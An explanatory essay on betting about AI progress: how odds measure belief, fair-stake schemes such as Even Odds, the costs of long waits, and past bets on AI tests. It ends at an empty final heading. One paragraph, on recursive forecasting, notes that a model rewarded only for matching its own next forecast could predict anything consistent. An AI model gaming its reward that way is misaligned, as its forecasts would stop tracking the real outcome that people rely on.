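The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 2022 tournament's 38 scored questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The accurate forecasters didn't share a long-run view that others could adopt, which is a reason for caution about using short records to choose whom to trust. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, when forecasts made eight years ahead can be scored. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this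 a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

For suite S, the error in the speed of progress is the most useful measure, because AI systems will miss the threshold only if their average speed over the decade falls below 23% of the 2026 speed. The five available ratios are 3.9 for MATH and 1.9, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7 for the 2025 tests. Their typical size (root mean square on a logarithmic scale) is a factor of 2.0, or 1.5 without MATH. The earlier calculation for suite S used a factor of 2, which was a guess but agrees with the result for all five.

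But those are errors over about one year, and they could shrink or grow over ten. If each year's error were unrelated to the last, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and a typical single-year error of a factor of 2 would shrink to about 25% in the ten-year average. A pass would then be nearly certain unless the final items are of a different kind. If the errors have a lasting cause, such as an end to the growth in computing power, they don't cancel, and ten years also leaves time for causes that a one-year forecast can ignore. We can't tell from five ratios in two separate years which case applies, so the larger typical error in the earlier calculation, a factor of 3, is still possible.

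The direction of past errors also matters, because the prediction about suite S can fail only if it greatly overestimates the speed of progress. None of the five ratios is close to 0.23. The closest thing to such a failure is the SWE-bench Verified forecast in *AI 2027*, where the log-odds rose by about a sixth of the predicted amount, though this was over a few months and near the top of the scale. Ben can fairly reply that all these forecasts date from years of rapid progress, so they can't show whether forecasters would fail to predict a slow decade.

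## What does a bet say about belief, and how should its odds and payment be set?

Anna and Ben can disagree about the next decade without consequence, but if they bet, whoever is wrong loses money. If Anna agrees to risk $300 to win $100 that a system will pass the invented suite S, she presumably thinks a pass is more than 75% likely. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently built theories of probability on this link between betting odds and belief, which de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) develops at length.

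Ramsey didn't think people could measure a degree of belief by how strongly they felt it, because they feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, gives the example of eating a slice of bread, which most people do without any strong feeling that it isn't poisonous. Ramsey instead defined the degree of a belief as the extent to which a person would act on it, and a bet is an action with numerical odds and stakes.

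### How odds can measure a belief

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a system passes suite S. In the procedure that Gillies describes, Anna names a price for the ticket before an experimenter decides whether she must buy or sell tickets at that price. If she thinks the system has a 90% chance of passing but names 80 cents, the experimenter can make her sell a ticket she values at 90 cents for 80. If she names 95 cents, he can make her buy at what she considers a loss. At 90 cents, she expects no loss from either buying or selling. Rabinowicz and Eriksson similarly define a fair bet as one that a person would take from either side.

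De Finetti had his students name such prices for Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, who nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

The size of the bet matters too. Few people want to stake their savings on an experiment, but Ramsey pointed out that people don't think carefully about tiny sums. Gillies believes there is usually a comfortable amount in between.

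According to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti regarded betting as a way to measure an existing opinion, not as a definition of probability. He worried that bets could mismeasure opinion because people may not value money in proportion to its amount, and because a person facing a bookmaker may have reasons to hide what they believe. He later preferred to measure opinion with a squared penalty like the Brier score.

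### Why ordinary bets reveal less

People who bet in public usually make an offer that their opponent can accept or refuse, and rarely let the opponent choose the side. Anna would accept the $300 to $100 bet whether her probability was 76% or 99%, so her acceptance gives only a lower bound on her belief.

The bound is even looser when people insist on equal stakes. Someone who is 99% sure and bets at even money has shown only that they think the claim is more than 50% likely. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan considers why people who claim to be certain still won't offer better odds. They may be bargaining, or see equal stakes as the obvious choice, or think that only equal stakes are fair. Caplan doubts that bargaining explains much, because insisting on equal stakes usually means no bet takes place.

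Refusing a bet is even weaker evidence of what someone believes. In the comments on another Econlib post (2018), Barkley Rosser called this kind of betting a "third rate macho game" and said he never bets, even when he is convinced he is right. We therefore can't infer his probabilities from his refusals.

For people who do bet, caution raises the probability of winning they need to accept a bet. Neth explains in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* that Ramsey's method assumes we already know how much the person values each amount of money. Suppose Anna has $10,000 and cares about percentage changes in her wealth, a common way to model caution. To risk $300 to win $100, she would need a probability of 75.4%, close to the 75% she would need without caution. She would need 79% to risk $3,000 to win $1,000, and 90% to risk $9,000 to win $3,000.

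Publicity can raise or lower the probability at which someone will accept a bet. If the attention from making the bet is worth $40 to Anna whether she wins or loses, she will take the $300 to $100 bet at any probability above 65%. If instead losing in public would feel as bad as losing another $100, she will want a probability of at least 80%.

Someone's willingness to bet against you is also evidence. Suppose Anna starts at 80%, but thinks somebody is one and a half times as likely to offer her this bet if every system will fall short as if one will pass, since some of the people offering may have inside knowledge. Once she gets the offer, her probability drops to 73% and she should refuse. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on forecasting, commented on Rischel's *Bets and updating* (2019) that bookmakers worry constantly about informed bettors. But Rischel warned that anyone who adopts the other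 side's probability whenever they hear a five-cent offer is hard to exploit through bets but very easy to fool.

Finally, a dollar may be worth more in one outcome than in the other. If Anna owns shares in AI companies, she will probably be richer if a system passes, so her winnings would matter less to her. If AI threatens her job, they would matter more. When a dollar is worth *m* times as much to her after a pass as after a failure, her break-even probability is

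300 / (300 + 100*m*).

This is 86% if *m* is one half and 60% if *m* is 2. The same accepted bet could therefore come from a shareholder who is at least 86% sure or from a worried employee who is only 61% sure. An observer who doesn't know the bettor's finances can't tell which of these is the case.

### Fair terms for Anna and Ben

Anna puts the chance of a pass at 90% and Ben puts it at 60%. If she buys a ticket from him that pays $1 if the systems pass, both expect a profit at any price between 60 and 90 cents. In *Even Odds* (2014), Scott Garrabrant calls a bet fair if both people expect the same profit. At a price of *x* dollars, Anna expects to gain 0.9 − *x* and Ben expects to gain *x* − 0.6, so the fair price is 75 cents, halfway between their probabilities, and each expects to gain 15 cents.

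Averaging their stated probabilities isn't safe, though, because either of them can lie. If Ben expects Anna to say 90%, he can say 88%, which raises the price to 89 cents and his expected gain to 29 cents per ticket.

Garrabrant solves this by letting the size of the bet depend on how far apart the two stated probabilities are. He required that both people expect the same profit and that neither can gain by lying, then solved a differential equation to find the stakes. One of his readers described the answer much more simply: "Each puts in the square of their surprise, then swap." Each person pays the other an agreed number of dollars multiplied by the payer's own Brier score.

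With a scale of $1,000, it works like this. If a system passes suite S, Anna owes 0.1² × $1,000 = $10 and Ben owes 0.4² × $1,000 = $160, so Ben pays her the difference of $150. If none passes, Anna owes 0.9² × $1,000 = $810 and Ben owes 0.6² × $1,000 = $360, so she pays him $450. Their expected gains are

Anna: 0.9 × $150 − 0.1 × $450 = $90
Ben: 0.4 × $450 − 0.6 × $150 = $90.

Anna risks $450 to win $150, so the odds are 3 to 1 on, which corresponds to the halfway probability of 75%. The two bettors can't both make $90. If the true chance is 75%, the bet has an expected value of zero for each of them.

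To see why honesty pays, suppose that Anna believes *a* but states *r*, while Ben states *b*. By her own beliefs, the expected Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*) + (*r* − *a*)² for her statement and *a*(1 − *a*) + (*b* − *a*)² for Ben's. She receives his score and pays hers, so with a scale of *D* dollars her expected gain is

*D* × [(*a* − *b*)² − (*r* − *a*)²].

She can't change the first square, since it depends on her belief and on Ben's number. Any lie makes the second square larger and reduces her expected gain. If she is honest, she expects to gain *D*(*a* − *b*)², and the same calculation gives Ben the same amount. With their numbers, that is $1,000 × 0.3² = $90.

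The next table shows what happens if Ben believes 60% but tells Anna something else.

| Ben states | Implied price of a $1 ticket | Anna risks | Ben risks | Ben's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65 cents | $650 | $350 | $50 |
| 60% (the truth) | 75 cents | $450 | $150 | $90 |
| 75% | 82.5 cents | $247.50 | $52.50 | $67.50 |
| 88% | 89 cents | $35.60 | $4.40 | $11.60 |

By saying 88% he gets a much better price but hardly any bet.

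The method also works for larger groups if each person pays their own score and receives the average of everyone else's. Oddly, a person in the middle can then profit without risk. If a third person joins Anna and Ben and states 75%, she collects $22.50 whether or not a system passes. She earns this by being closer to the middle than Anna or Ben.

#### Where Even Odds falls short

The stakes are often smaller than people expect. In Garrabrant's example, two people each willing to bet up to $25 give probabilities of 99% and 67%, and end up risking $13.28 and $2.72. A reader who introduced the method in a betting thread reported that two prominent users had refused to use it again for this reason. The penalty for extreme claims is also small. If one person says 99.999% and the other says 99%, each expects to gain only about 10 cents on a $1,000 scale.

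Multiplying both stakes until one person reaches their limit brings back the reason to lie, because a false statement no longer shrinks the bet. So Anna and Ben have to fix the scale before either gives a probability. They should also agree not to make a second bet with any leftover money, because if they expect one, they may distort their first answers to get better terms later.

The argument for honesty also assumes that Anna and Ben care only about expected dollars. If losing $450 would hurt Anna badly, she can make the bet smaller by stating a number closer to Ben's. Scaling down the payments would keep her answer closer to what she believes.

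### How much to risk

The Kelly criterion, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, is a common rule for choosing the size of a bet. It gives the fraction of a person's money that makes that money grow fastest over a long series of bets. For someone who believes *p* and can buy a $1 ticket at price *x*, the fraction is

(*p* − *x*) / (1 − *x*).

Under the Kelly criterion, Anna should bet 0.15 / 0.25 = 60% of her money at a price of 75 cents. Ben buys the opposite ticket for 25 cents and believes it has a 40% chance of paying, so he should bet 0.15 / 0.75 = 20% of his. With the $1,000 scale, their stakes of $450 and $150 match these percentages if each has set aside $750 for betting.

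Sixty per cent is a lot to put on one forecast. If Anna's probability should really be 80%, she should stake 20%, and at 75% she should stake nothing. Many bettors therefore risk half of the Kelly amount or less. A single ten-year bet calls for even more caution, because there is no long series in which good bets can make up for a bad one.

### What ten years of waiting costs

Money in a ten-year bet could have been earning interest. At 5% a year, $1 grows to $1.63 in ten years. If two people each lock up $1 without interest, the winner gets $2, so the bet beats the bank only if

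2*p* > 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63.

That means a probability of at least 81%. Without the wait, 50% would have been enough.

The effect on Anna and Ben is worse because Anna has to put up most of the money. Their pot is $600. Her $450 would grow to $733 in the bank over ten years, so she would lose out even if she were certain to win. Ben's $150 would grow to $244, so he would need a 41% chance of winning instead of 25%, and he believes he has 40%. Neither would take the bet, though each had expected to gain $90 from it before counting interest.

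This table compares four ways of holding the money, all at 5% interest.

| Arrangement | Chance of a pass Anna needs | Chance of no pass Ben needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invested, and the winner gets all the income | 75% | 25% |
| Invested, but the holder keeps half the income | 93% | 31% |
| Locked up without interest | impossible | 41% |
| No deposit, but a 20% chance that the loser doesn't pay | 79% | 29% |

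The half-income row follows the rule at Long Bets, a service run by the Long Now Foundation. Both bettors put up the same amount, at least $200 each, and the winner's chosen charity receives both stakes plus half of the investment income. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), Jeff Kaufman calculated that, at a 7% return, someone who bets $1,000 for ten years and wins gets about $2,967 to their charity. If they had put the $1,000 in a charitable fund instead, it would have grown to $1,967, so they need about a 66% chance of winning to break even. Someone who is 60% confident breaks even on a six-year bet, and someone who is 75% confident breaks even on a 16-year bet.

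The foundation's share becomes very large for longer bets. Kaufman's earlier *Long Term Bets* (2019) estimates it at the equivalent of a 41% fee on a thirty-year bet, assuming 2% inflation and a 4% real return.

Gwern reached a harsher result in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* because he assumed the service invested cautiously and earned only 3%, while the stock market returned 7%. Under those assumptions, someone making a ten-year bet needs a 73% chance of winning to match the market, and a bet longer than about 18 years returns less than the market even for someone certain to win. Anna and Ben couldn't use the service because it accepts only equal stakes, and Ben, who thinks a pass is more likely than not, wouldn't bet against one at even money.

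Gwern also looked at predictions on the site whose dates had passed. The people who made them had paid $50 to register them and would presumably have accepted bets at equal stakes, which suggests that these people were at least 50% confident. By his count, false predictions outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. A willingness to bet may show that people believe something, but it doesn't show that they have good reasons.

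#### Who holds the money?

If the two people trust each other, they can leave their money where it is and settle when the bet ends. Kaufman usually does this, confirming the bet by email. For larger sums or when there is less trust, he has used a joint investment account. He also suggests that a mutual friend could invest the stakes and give the whole amount to the winner's charity, which would avoid Long Bets' fee.

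Without a deposit, the loser might die, go broke, lose touch or refuse to pay. If the risk of this is about 2% a year, it adds up to about 18% over a decade. As the table shows, that does far less damage than locking up the money without interest. Depositing the money in an account that earns a normal return is better still, if both people trust whoever controls it.

When the investor Warren Buffett bet that an index of US shares would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years, he arranged for the stakes to earn a return. According to Gwern, he and his opponent registered the bet at Long Bets but didn't let the service hold the money. They put $640,000 into a US government bond, which was worth $1 million by 2012, and then moved the money into shares of Buffett's company.

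### Paying before the result

An ordinary bet makes no sense for someone who expects an outcome in which money would be worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, feared that AI might end the world. Caplan thought this fanciful, but if Yudkowsky had made an ordinary bet with him and been right, he could never have collected his winnings.

Caplan and Yudkowsky solved the problem by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms, which Caplan (2017) first published that January. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if people are still walking around on Earth. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

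Thirteen years of interest shift this bet away from even money. If money earns 2% a year above inflation, $100 becomes $129 by 2030. Yudkowsky then expects to come out ahead if he thinks the chance of having to repay $200 is below 65%, which means a chance of catastrophe above 35%. Caplan expects to come out ahead if he thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 35%. At a real interest rate of 5.5%, $100 doubles by 2030, and the deal is good for Yudkowsky at any probability of disaster. Caplan describes the bet as mainly a wager that real rates will stay below 5.5%.

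Yudkowsky also had a motive other than money. Caplan had won all his public bets, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to keep the world from ending. Because of this motive and the uncertain interest rate, the bet is a poor measure of what Yudkowsky believed.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second such bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid him $250, and Colburn will owe $500 plus inflation if the world survives until 2030. Because less than four years remained, this is like borrowing at more than 18% a year above inflation. An ordinary loan at a lower rate would suit a pessimist better, since he wouldn't have to repay that either if the world ended.

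Caplan goes further and argues that people who take such pessimism seriously should borrow heavily now, though he has never met one who claimed to do so. That isn't strong evidence that they are insincere, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 30% still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt.

Anna might expect a system that could pass suite S to create such abundance that money would matter much less. Ben could then pay her $100 now, and she would owe him $400, adjusted for inflation, if no system had passed by the deadline. Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that no system will pass, and Anna thinks there is a 10% chance. He therefore expects to get back $160, while she expects to repay $40, so each expects to gain $60 before interest. With real interest of 2% a year, the repayment would have to be nearly $490 to keep their expected gains equal.

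The weakness of prepayment is that one person bears all the risk of default. If there is a 20% chance that Anna won't pay, Ben's expected payout drops from $160 to $128. Anna faces no such risk because she already has Ben's money.

### Settling every five years

In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Tamay Besiroglu proposed a way to avoid waiting ten years or more for a bet's result. Two people bet on a distant event but agree to reconsider the bet after, say, five years. Each then privately reports their current odds to someone they both trust, who announces both sets of odds together. Either person can then end the bet, in which case the one whose original odds were closer to the average of the new odds receives money in proportion to how far the odds have moved. If neither ends it, they repeat the process five years later.

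For Anna and Ben, the starting price is 75% and the pot is $600. Suppose that in 2031 she reports 95% and he reports 85%. Their average is 90%, 15 points above the starting price, so Ben pays her 0.15 × $600 = $90 to close the bet. If the average had fallen to 60%, she would have paid him $90.

Both bettors have a reason to exaggerate. Besiroglu's safeguard requires each to accept further bets with the other at the odds they have just reported. If Anna believes 95% but reports 100%, the average rises by 2.5 points and she gains $15. But Ben can then sell her new tickets for $1 each, which she thinks are worth only 95 cents. If he can sell her more than 300, she expects to lose more than the $15 she gained. In general, honesty is the better choice only if the new bet can be more than half the size of the old one. So the bettors can leave the original bet early, but they may have to take on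 another large one to do it.

Another difficulty, which MichaelStJules raised in a comment on the proposal, is that money may change hands even if nobody has learned anything. If Anna had bargained well in 2026 and got a price of 65%, and neither had changed their mind by 2031, the average of their reports would be 75% and Ben would owe her $60. Starting at the midpoint, as Even Odds does, prevents this if both were honest at the start.

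Another reader, Dagon, objected that there is no reason to expect two people's opinions to move closer to the truth if no evidence arrives in the meantime. He recommended betting on nearer events that they disagree about. Anna and Ben could easily do this with suite S by betting on the best score at the end of 2028. But that bet wouldn't always test the disagreement they care about. If Ben's doubts are about a few especially hard final items, he and Anna may expect the same score in 2028 and still disagree about 2036.

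In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun describes a similar chain for getting long-range forecasts from AI models that care only about rewards they will receive soon. In August, a model predicts its September forecast, which in turn predicts its October forecast of a November election. Each forecast earns a reward for matching the next, and the election result decides the reward for the last one. Arun stresses that the chain must end in this result, because otherwise the model could predict anything as long as its later predictions agreed. A consistent bias can also grow from one step to the next.

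Both problems apply to people. If Anna and Ben always close their bets after five years, they are rewarded for predicting each other's future opinions, and the actual score may never decide a bet. The arrangement works best if they are willing to keep a bet open until the deadline whenever they can't agree.

### Markets and scored forecasts

On a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. Anna doesn't have to find Ben, negotiate with him or wait until 2036. If the price rises, she can sell her ticket to a stranger, so nobody has to rely on anyone's reported beliefs. In a comment on *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, Gwern said that markets such as PredictIt achieve more in about a week than Long Bets had in almost two decades.

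However, the market price is not any one person's probability. If Anna buys at 70 cents, she again shows only a lower bound on her probability, and the price also depends on how much money the other traders have. Somebody also has to set up a market on suite S, and if hardly anyone trades there, she may find no buyer when she wants to sell.

Interest also distorts the price. If the market pays no interest on traders' money, a ticket certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only 61 cents today at an annual interest rate of 5%. Anna, who puts the probability at 90%, would pay at most 55 cents if she planned to keep her ticket to the end. An outsider who read her top price as a probability would think she was less confident than Ben.

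A scored forecast avoids these difficulties. Anna writes down 90%, Ben writes down 60%, and the Brier score gives each of them a reason to be truthful without an opponent, a deposit or a fee. The forecast also records exact probabilities instead of bounds. But a bad score matters little to them unless somebody follows their record. A prize for the best score on a single question isn't a reliable remedy, because it would tempt people to claim certainty.

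Even Odds turns such a forecast into a bet at whatever scale the two people like. With a $10 scale, neither needs to worry about risk or lost interest. But if a system passes suite S, Ben will owe Anna $1.50, and by then neither may remember the bet.

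## How have past bets on AI tests turned out?

Anna and Ben would have to wait ten years to settle a bet on the invented suite S. Other people have made shorter bets on what AI systems would soon be able to do, and some have ended. In the table, the "AI side" is whoever wins if the systems succeed.

| Bet | What AI has to do | Deadline | AI side risks / can win | AI side breaks even at | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
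| Tomás B. against Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) | Reach at least two of seven milestones | 1 January 2026 | $500 / $500 | 50% | Opponents conceded in 2023 |
| Nathan Helm-Burger against Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) | The same | 1 January 2030 | $1,500 / $500 | 75% | Opponents conceded in 2023 |
| Scott Alexander against Vitor (2022) | Draw three of five scenes correctly | 1 June 2025 | $100 / $100 | 50% | AI side won |
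| Matthew Barnett against Bryan Caplan (2023) | Get an A on five of six economics exams | 30 January 2029 | $500 / $500 | 50%, before interest | Open |
| Miles Brundage against Gary Marcus (2024) | Do eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | $20,000 / $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| Tamay Besiroglu against Daniel Litt (2025) | Write papers good enough for a top mathematics journal | 2030 | $250 / $750 | 25% | Litt conceded in August 2026 |

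Only Alexander's bet ended with a ruling under its own terms. In three others the losing side gave up before the deadline.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong claimed a better than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated, and they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen:

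- a model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU;
- a lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices;
- a model scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator;
- a model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer to each;
- an AI system wins a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad;
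- a robot washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed without breaking any;
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even money for a deadline at the start of 2026 and 3 to 1 in their own favour for 2030. Two LessWrong readers accepted, one for each date.

Barnett said openly that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. This sounds odd, but he and Besiroglu were risking $500 to win $1,500, so they broke even at 500 / (500 + 1,500) = 25%. If he thought they had a 40% chance of winning, the expected gain was

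0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300.

A bettor can therefore have good reason to take a bet he thinks he will probably lose. That summer, after Google's Minerva model did so well on MATH, Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. Those are the break-even points for the two bets, so by his own estimate he could no longer expect to profit from either.

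The number of milestones made the bets riskier than they looked. If each of the seven has a probability *q* and they are independent, the chance that at most one happens is (1 − *q*)⁷ + 7*q*(1 − *q*)⁶. This falls to 50% when *q* is only 23%, and to 25% when *q* is 34%. Someone could consider every item on the list unlikely, at 25% each, and still be on the wrong side of the even-money bet. (Correlation between the milestones would have helped Barnett and Besiroglu.)

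Several readers objected that the bet didn't test the claim it was meant to answer. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can consistently refuse a bet that requires 75% confidence in something else. Barnett replied that the milestones fall well short of AGI, so such a person should give them much more than 30%. That seems right, but the person's estimate could still be below 75%.

Another reader was willing to take the 2030 bet on the condition that a deliberate or coordinated slowdown by the major labs would void it. Someone asked whether OpenAI had already triggered this condition by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it. The reader who proposed it wasn't sure, because OpenAI had built the model quickly and then held it back.

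### What Barnett got wrong

Barnett later went through the list and concluded that the bet had been a bad one even for someone who expected AI to develop slowly. His main mistake was not looking closely at the tests. He had relied on other people, including MATH's creators, who described it as a set of hard competition problems. When he downloaded it, he found that many of the problems were routine, some of them simple enough for the calculation website Wolfram Alpha. He later put the routine share at about 80%. He was also misled by the old record of 6.9%, because it came from a version of GPT-2, and MATH's creators hadn't trained anything larger on the problems.

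He had made a similar mistake with APPS. Google's DeepMind had reported in a paper on its AlphaCode system that a program could pass all of a problem's test cases and still be wrong. For the olympiad, he had relied on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who may have overstated how hard it is to win a gold medal.

Barnett had assumed that random guessing on MMLU would get 20% of the questions right, but they have four options, so it gets 25%. The error made little difference, because a model that guesses when unsure needs to know 73% of the answers to score 80%, compared with 75% under his assumption. His bigger mistake was overlooking the trend, which pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. A reader of the retrospective thought Barnett was now being too dismissive, since untrained people score only about 35% on the test.

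He had also failed to extend the trend in training compute, which was doubling every six months. Seven more doublings over the next three and a half years would have multiplied compute by 128, easily passing his limit. But compute grows that fast only if somebody keeps paying for it, so this was a weaker reason to expect him to lose than the state of the tests.

He had wanted to hold Tesla to a human standard but hadn't worked out what that was. He noted afterwards that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. But his definition of a major mistake was stricter than that comparison suggests, because it included any gross traffic violation and any failure to reach the destination, and many human drivers would fail by that definition. The dishwashing robot was the only item on which he still thought he and Besiroglu had been fundamentally right.

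Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, but he thought he very likely would, and he didn't want to win on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money on the condition that he could return it if AI progress turned out to be slow.

Later events supported the decision. AI systems reached the MATH and olympiad milestones in 2024 and 2025, which would probably have been enough to lose the 2026 bet. In early 2025, traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance.

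A reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against. Barnett disagreed, because he had never thought that good test scores would quickly change the world. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. If it meant radically transforming human life, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047, still more than two decades after his date for the exams.

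### Six economics exams

Barnett had already bet on the other side by the time he conceded. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students, and Caplan took the result as evidence that enthusiasts cherry-pick. Barnett thought a D was remarkable for a kind of program that could hardly understand English ten years earlier, and he proposed a bet.

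Caplan (2023) set out the terms of his bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, with one attempt at each, and mark its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may throw out an unfair exam and substitute an older one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four, the bet is cancelled.

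The stakes are $500 each, but Barnett paid his in advance. If he wins, he presumably gets it back along with Caplan's $500, since he couldn't profit otherwise. At 5% interest, his $500 would have grown to $670 by 2029, so he needs a 67% chance of collecting the $1,000 to break even, not 50%. Caplan wrote that the terms already compensated Barnett for expected inflation. Since the stakes are equal, that compensation must be in the difficulty of the test, which makes it harder to infer what either man believed from the odds. Barnett also loses his money if either of them dies or becomes incapacitated.

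Caplan's reasoning was a base rate. By his estimate, at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver far too little. He later said that by 2029 he would not have been surprised by an even mix of As and Bs. If each of the six exams had an independent 50% chance of an A, the AI would get at least five As with probability

6 × 0.5⁶ + 0.5⁶ = 7/64 = 11%.

So on that view Caplan had about an 89% chance of winning.

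#### GPT-4 takes the exam

GPT-4 came out two months after the bet. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm. An A requires 60, and only three students had done better. Barnett reported in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he ran the exam separately and gave it 66, imitating Caplan's strictness.

The two totals are close, but the scores on each part of the exam differ a great deal. Barnett gave GPT-4's answers 49 out of 60 on the true-or-false questions and 17 out of 40 on the longer ones, while Caplan gave 41 and 32. The differences come partly from the marking and partly from the model, which answered one of the true-or-false questions correctly for Barnett and wrongly for Caplan. A single run marked by one person is a noisy measurement, and the bet allows only one run per exam.

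Caplan first suspected that the new model had trained on his exam, since he had published it and its answers on his blog. Friends assured him that the model's training data was no more recent than the old one's. To check, he gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before, for which he had no earlier exams. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that the model got the highest score in the class.

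GPT-4's grade may have depended partly on the kind of question asked. When Caplan tested it, it got full marks on only two questions, and both asked what a particular author had argued, which favors a model that has read far more than any student. If it had scored only its average for the other true-or-false questions on those two, its total would have been 63.5, which is still narrowly an A. Caplan writes the exams, so he could drop such questions, and Barnett could only appeal to Tabarrok.

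#### Why Caplan didn't concede

Caplan admitted that relying on base rates had failed, but he didn't concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is about right if the AI has an independent 90% chance of an A on each exam, since it would then get fewer than five As 11% of the time. But Barnett can choose the best model available near the deadline, and one much better than GPT-4 would make a lucky win for Caplan less likely.

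Waiting is also cheaper. Conceding in March 2023 would have cost Caplan $1,000 at once. With a 12.5% chance of winning, his expected payment was $875, due almost six years later. About $660 invested at 5% would cover that.

He doesn't seem to have conceded since. In his 2026 post about the bet with Greg Colburn, he grants that AI has developed much faster than most people expected, but doesn't mention the exams. The exam bet formally stays open until he gives six midterms to a model that Barnett picks.

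Barnett conceded the 2022 bets when he thought he would probably lose, while Caplan kept his open because he still had a small chance of winning. They may have had similar beliefs about their own chances, so a list of concessions partly reflects how willing people are to concede early.

The bet also affects Caplan's reputation as a bettor, since Barnett credited him with 24 straight wins before it. In March 2024, a year after GPT-4 got an A, Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still described him as never having lost a public bet.

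### Five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to end his bet early but ultimately saw it through to the deadline. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly. For example, when asked to draw an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear within a few months. A commenter called Vitor thought they showed that the system had no real model of the world.

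They bet $100 at even money on five descriptions, including the fox and a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025 the best available system would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for three of the five scenes. If the two men disagreed, Gwern would decide. (Surge AI's account gives the stake as $3,000, but the terms that Alexander quotes say $100.)

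Ten attempts per scene made the test easier than it sounds. If a system has an independent 10% chance of getting each picture right, it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. It would then have a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more of the five scenes, which would be enough for Alexander to win.

In September 2022, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He counted three successes for Google's Imagen: the llama, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Imagen did not draw people, so the scenes used robots instead, and Alexander accepted one as a farmer partly because it wore a hat. Another Google system, Parti, got two scenes right and drew a third correctly on its eleventh attempt, one more than the bet allowed.

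Many of his readers thought he was being too lenient, and Surge AI asked its professional raters to check. First it showed people the pictures and had them guess the descriptions, which helps because people who already know what a picture is meant to show tend to see it there. Nobody guessed that the robot with the basketball was a farmer or was in a cathedral, or that the bell was on the llama's tail. Several noticed that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand, not being held, which the article's writer admitted missing.

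Ten raters then judged each picture against its description. Nine approved the best picture of the cat and five approved the best picture of the llama, but the pictures of the farmer failed completely. Surge AI concluded that the bet should continue, and Alexander agreed to wait.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* follows the scores over the three years:

| Date | Best system tried | Scenes correct | Who judged |
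|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

The final pictures all came out right on the first try, though Gwern had to decide whether the basketball was red. He accepted it because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

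Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast was less accurate. He had expected the problem to go away within months, but by Surge AI's standard the systems were still one scene short after a year and a half. The bet gave him three years, so it tested a much weaker claim than the one that started the argument. It also left the argument about understanding unsettled. The winning system still made mistakes when Alexander asked it for a single picture combining most of the earlier details with a newspaper headline.

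### A paper for a top journal

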